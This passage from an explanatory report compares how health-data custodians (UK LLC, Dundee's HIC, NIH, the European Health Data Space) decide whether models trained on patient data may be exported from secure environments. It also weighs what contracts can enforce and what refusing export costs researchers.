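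This rule is simple to apply, and because no model leaves, it doesn't rely on a test to catch leaky ones. But it treats a network that has memorised patient data the same as one trained with strong differential privacy. The policy also doesn't define "AI model", so it is unclear whether it covers the hospital's logistic regression, whose 21 numbers a researcher could put in an ordinary table of results. UK LLC describes the policy as still evolving.

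The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) decides case by case whether to release a model. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, researchers may have to fill in a triage form at the start of a project, and staff check it again before export. Staff also review the training data, any contracts with third parties and the project's data protection assessment. A technical expert with full access to the model's parameters then attacks the model and reports how likely it is to reveal individual records. HIC can refuse the request whatever the result, and it warns that these reviews take longer because they involve several teams.

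HIC also scans incoming models for malware, asks for a licence and looks for evidence that the models were trained only on data HIC is allowed to host. Moving a model between two projects inside the TRE counts as an export followed by an import, because the second project's researchers may not have permission to see the first project's data.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a narrower ban. In 2025 it told researchers with access to its controlled genomic data that they may share generative models trained on that data, or the models' parameters, only with people approved to use the same data. The researchers also may not keep the models after their project ends. NIH openly publishes summary statistics from most genomic studies, so it evidently considers a generative model closer to the original records than to summary statistics.

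Most of the rules on research access in the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records, will apply from March 2029. Researchers will be able to train algorithms in secure processing environments but may download only non-personal data, so whether a model can leave will probably depend on the EDPB's test.

| Custodian or system | Can a trained model leave? | Main conditions |
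|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | No | Researchers can share code with others inside the TRE |
| HIC | Sometimes | Staff review the project and attack the model, and may still refuse |
| Eastern England Secure Data Environment | Sometimes | Checkers use attack results to release the model, return it for revision or refuse it |
| NIH controlled genomic data | Generative models can go only to approved users of the same data | Researchers must not keep them after the project |
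| European Health Data Space | Probably, if the model is anonymous | Most research rules apply from 2029 |

### What can a contract enforce?

The hospital's contract can forbid the company from attacking the model, sharing it or using it for anything except discharge planning. It can also require the company to report security breaches, accept inspections and delete the file when the licence ends. If the company breaks these terms and the hospital can prove it, the hospital can claim damages or ask a court to stop the misuse.

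However, a contract doesn't bind a thief who breaks into the company, and it may not bind a later holder who never signed it. It also can't restore a patient's privacy once her diagnosis is public. And the hospital can't enforce terms if it never learns the company broke them.

A contract can't make a model that leaks personal data anonymous. The EDPB's draft guidelines treat contractual terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. The draft also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and people can be identified by accident.

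A ban in law carries more weight, because regulators can generally assume that people obey the law. In Britain, it is a crime to re-identify people from de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data. It is unclear how this applies to extracting records from a model. But the EDPB would not rely on a legal ban if there were evidence that nobody effectively monitored or enforced it.

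Contracts are more useful for problems that appear later. The EDPB notes that anonymous data can become personal data again as attacks improve. If a new attack worked on the logistic regression in five years, the hospital would want the company to be contractually required to replace its copy and tell its customers to do the same. The hospital should agree those terms while it can still refuse to send the file.

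### What does a refusal cost?

UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to take models out to train them further, test them on outside data or use them in clinics, but its ban prevents this. Researchers also can't bring in supplementary training data with a model, so they can't easily get round the ban by moving outside data into the TRE.

Testing on outside data is probably the most serious loss, because a model that works well in one hospital may fail in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis-prediction model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. If the hospital's readmission model had a similar weakness, other hospitals could discover it only by running the model on their own patients.

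Researchers can sometimes publish their code and let other hospitals train their own versions. That works for a logistic regression, but each hospital needs enough patients, and the resulting models will differ from the original, so training them doesn't test it. Other hospitals can test the original through a query service, but they then have to send their patients' records to the server, which may need separate permission.
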